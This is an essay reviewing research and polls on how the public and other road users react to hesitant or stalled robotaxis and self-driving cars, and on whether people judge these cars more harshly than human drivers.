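Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, published in The Conversation, reports that the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to halt, sometimes over something as minor as a misplaced traffic cone. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that at four-way stops the car waits a long time, starts at the same moment as somebody else, and stops again, so other drivers can't tell whether it is going. The footage shows how such confusion arises but not how often, because people upload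 the unusual moments.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a merging experiment in which one participant complained that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others found the automated cars aggressive. Unpredictable speed seems to have bothered people whether the car hesitated or pushed ahead, so a company that reduces hesitation by making its cars accelerate abruptly may just get complaints about aggression instead.

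Drivers behind automated cars may feel uneasy before anything goes wrong. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, people with aggressive or moderate driving styles felt more anxious following an automated car than a human-driven one. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla owners described switching off their driver assistance because they worried that it was angering the drivers behind them. One did this whenever the car turned too slowly for an impatient driver behind.

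Frustration also makes people bolder. *Integrating Neurophysiological Sensors and Driver Models* (2019) describes an experiment in which frustrated male drivers waited for a gap in oncoming traffic. They accepted a short gap 97 percent of the time if the approaching car was automated and 37 percent of the time if a person was driving it. Waiting for a gap had frustrated them, not an automated car's hesitation, so the result is better evidence that people exploit automated cars than that they resent them.

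The clearest findings concern braking. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field study at a crosswalk, found that both pedestrians and passengers had more confidence in an automated car when it braked gently than when it braked hard. A display inside the car reassured passengers during hard braking but made no measurable difference during gentle braking. These results support slowing early, which also gives the driver behind more time to react.

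Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that robotaxis did not follow human social norms and sometimes hesitated so much that they could not move forward. Some also mentioned that services stopped in bad weather. The researchers note that this may look like avoidance to users, even if the company intends it as a safety measure.

Without a direct test, nobody can say whether people forgive a hesitant human driver more readily than a hesitant robotaxi. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could have the same car pause for 10 seconds at a green light, make it look driverless in half of the trials, and record how soon the driver behind honks or overtakes and how annoyed he says he is.

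### Riders, robotaxi cities and everywhere else

In the Pew survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Riding may reassure people, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to book a ride. Only 5 percent of adults had ridden in a driverless car, so about 70 percent of those who were extremely or very comfortable with the idea had never done it. Companies therefore had many willing people to draw on, and this gap in comfort doesn't show how much a ride reassures people.

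Comparing places is harder because pollsters ask different questions. *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* (Mass Transit) reports a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, taken after the blackout but before the July 4 stalls. YouGov asked 1,002 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Britain the same questions. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a poll by Liaison Strategies.

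| Place and date | Driverless service there? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2026 | Yes | 42% call self-driving cars a good thing, 18% react negatively, 39% have mixed feelings |
| Los Angeles County, February to May 2026 | Yes | 9% consider them safe from crashes |
| United States, August 2025 | In some cities | At equal cost, 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9% a driverless one |
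| Britain, October 2025 | No | At equal cost, 85% would choose a human driver and 6% a driverless taxi |
| Toronto, November 2026 | No | Residents accept tests, but only with a human behind the wheel |

San Francisco looks friendlier to robotaxis than the other places, but Los Angeles shows that having them in the area isn't enough to make residents favor them. Only 5 percent of Los Angeles County residents had used one in the previous year, so most had only seen the cars from the outside, if at all.

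GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) found that support for driverless passenger service among San Francisco voters rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent. GrowSF is an advocacy group, but it asked the same question both times, and the second poll had 802 respondents. The first poll came shortly after that summer's coning protests and disputes over blocked streets. Support grew even though a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October, but Cruise's later exit may have helped Waymo.

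The Chronicle's question let people choose "mixed", and many of those who did might have said "somewhat support" to GrowSF. The Chronicle's 42 percent therefore doesn't mean that robotaxis lost a third of their supporters because of the blackout.

### Ridership and complaints after the blackout

Any loss of passengers from the blackout did not last long. Waymo's California rides set a record the following September. But Waymo was also adding cars, and weekly figures for San Francisco before and after December 20 are not public, so a small local drop could easily go unnoticed in the statewide totals.

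Ridership is a poor measure of annoyance because most of the people stuck behind the cars were not customers. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

Complaints would be a better measure, but counts of city hotline calls about robotaxis are hard to find. The closest figures are San Francisco's incident reports, which come largely from city staff. A resident who waits five minutes behind a stalled car may not know where to complain, and one angry neighbor can file 20 reports about the same corner. A useful series would count each complainant once and adjust for robotaxi miles in each neighborhood.

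### Why people might judge robotaxis more harshly

People may blame machines more than humans because they expect machines to be consistent. A human who hesitates at an empty junction might be tired or lost, but these excuses don't apply to a robotaxi. If this explanation were right, the gap in blame between machines and humans should be largest in easy situations. The experiment with 198 people gives it only weak support, because easy mistakes drew more blame than hard ones for both humans and machines.

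A related idea is betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect us. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Companies sell robotaxis largely on safety, and a robotaxi stops in the road to be safe. If it then blocks an ambulance, the precaution itself causes harm. I expect that to anger people more than an ordinary traffic jam, but these experiments did not test it.

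When an empty car stalls, other road users also have nobody to reason with. Brown and his colleagues point out that human drivers settle misunderstandings with a wave or an apologetic look. The crosswalk study provides some indirect evidence that such signals help, since a display on the outside of the car increased pedestrians' confidence. But in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants who argued that a machine can't be at fault held both the driver and the manufacturer less responsible. The lack of a driver may therefore make a stall more frustrating without making people blame the company more.

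The simplest explanation is that the people delayed gain nothing from the trip. This fits Los Angeles, where about 95 percent of residents had not used the service in the past year. That alone is not a double standard, because a driver stuck behind somebody else's Uber gains nothing either. The difference may be that the Uber usually has a visible passenger or is about to collect one, whereas a robotaxi is often empty. If so, an empty robotaxi should annoy people more than an occupied one making the same stop, which researchers could easily check.

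For stalls, the last two explanations seem more plausible to me than the expectation of consistency, mainly because they concern what a blocked driver can see. There is almost no direct evidence on this question.

### Is the public harsher, or only the news?

The rival view is that people treat robots and humans much alike, and that news coverage makes the public look angrier than it is. Coverage is uneven. Shariff and colleagues note that about 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, and none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as Uber's crash in Tempe. Research can also exaggerate the contrast. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) observes that studies overwhelmingly measure how risky automated cars seem and rarely measure how risky people find the human drivers around them. Surveys that cover only automated cars cannot show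 whether people hold them to a different standard than human drivers.

In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* poll, 5 percent of Americans said they would feel very safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 23 percent in a car driven by a person. The experiments on safety demands and blame gave participants comparable facts about the human and the machine, so lopsided coverage of particular crashes can't fully explain their results.

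News coverage may nonetheless have caused some of the harshness that researchers then measured. In American Automobile Association polls, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, the month after the Tempe crash. Shariff and colleagues, who cite these polls, ran their own large experiment that May. In the robotaxi interviews, the absence of bad news gave users a baseline of trust.

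The evidence for the rival view is strongest in San Francisco. Voters there who thought well of robotaxis outnumbered those who thought badly of them by more than two to one, even though residents had lived through the blackout and videos of the cars' blunders still often went viral. Another 39 percent had mixed feelings, which seems reasonable, since the cars crash less but sometimes block the street.
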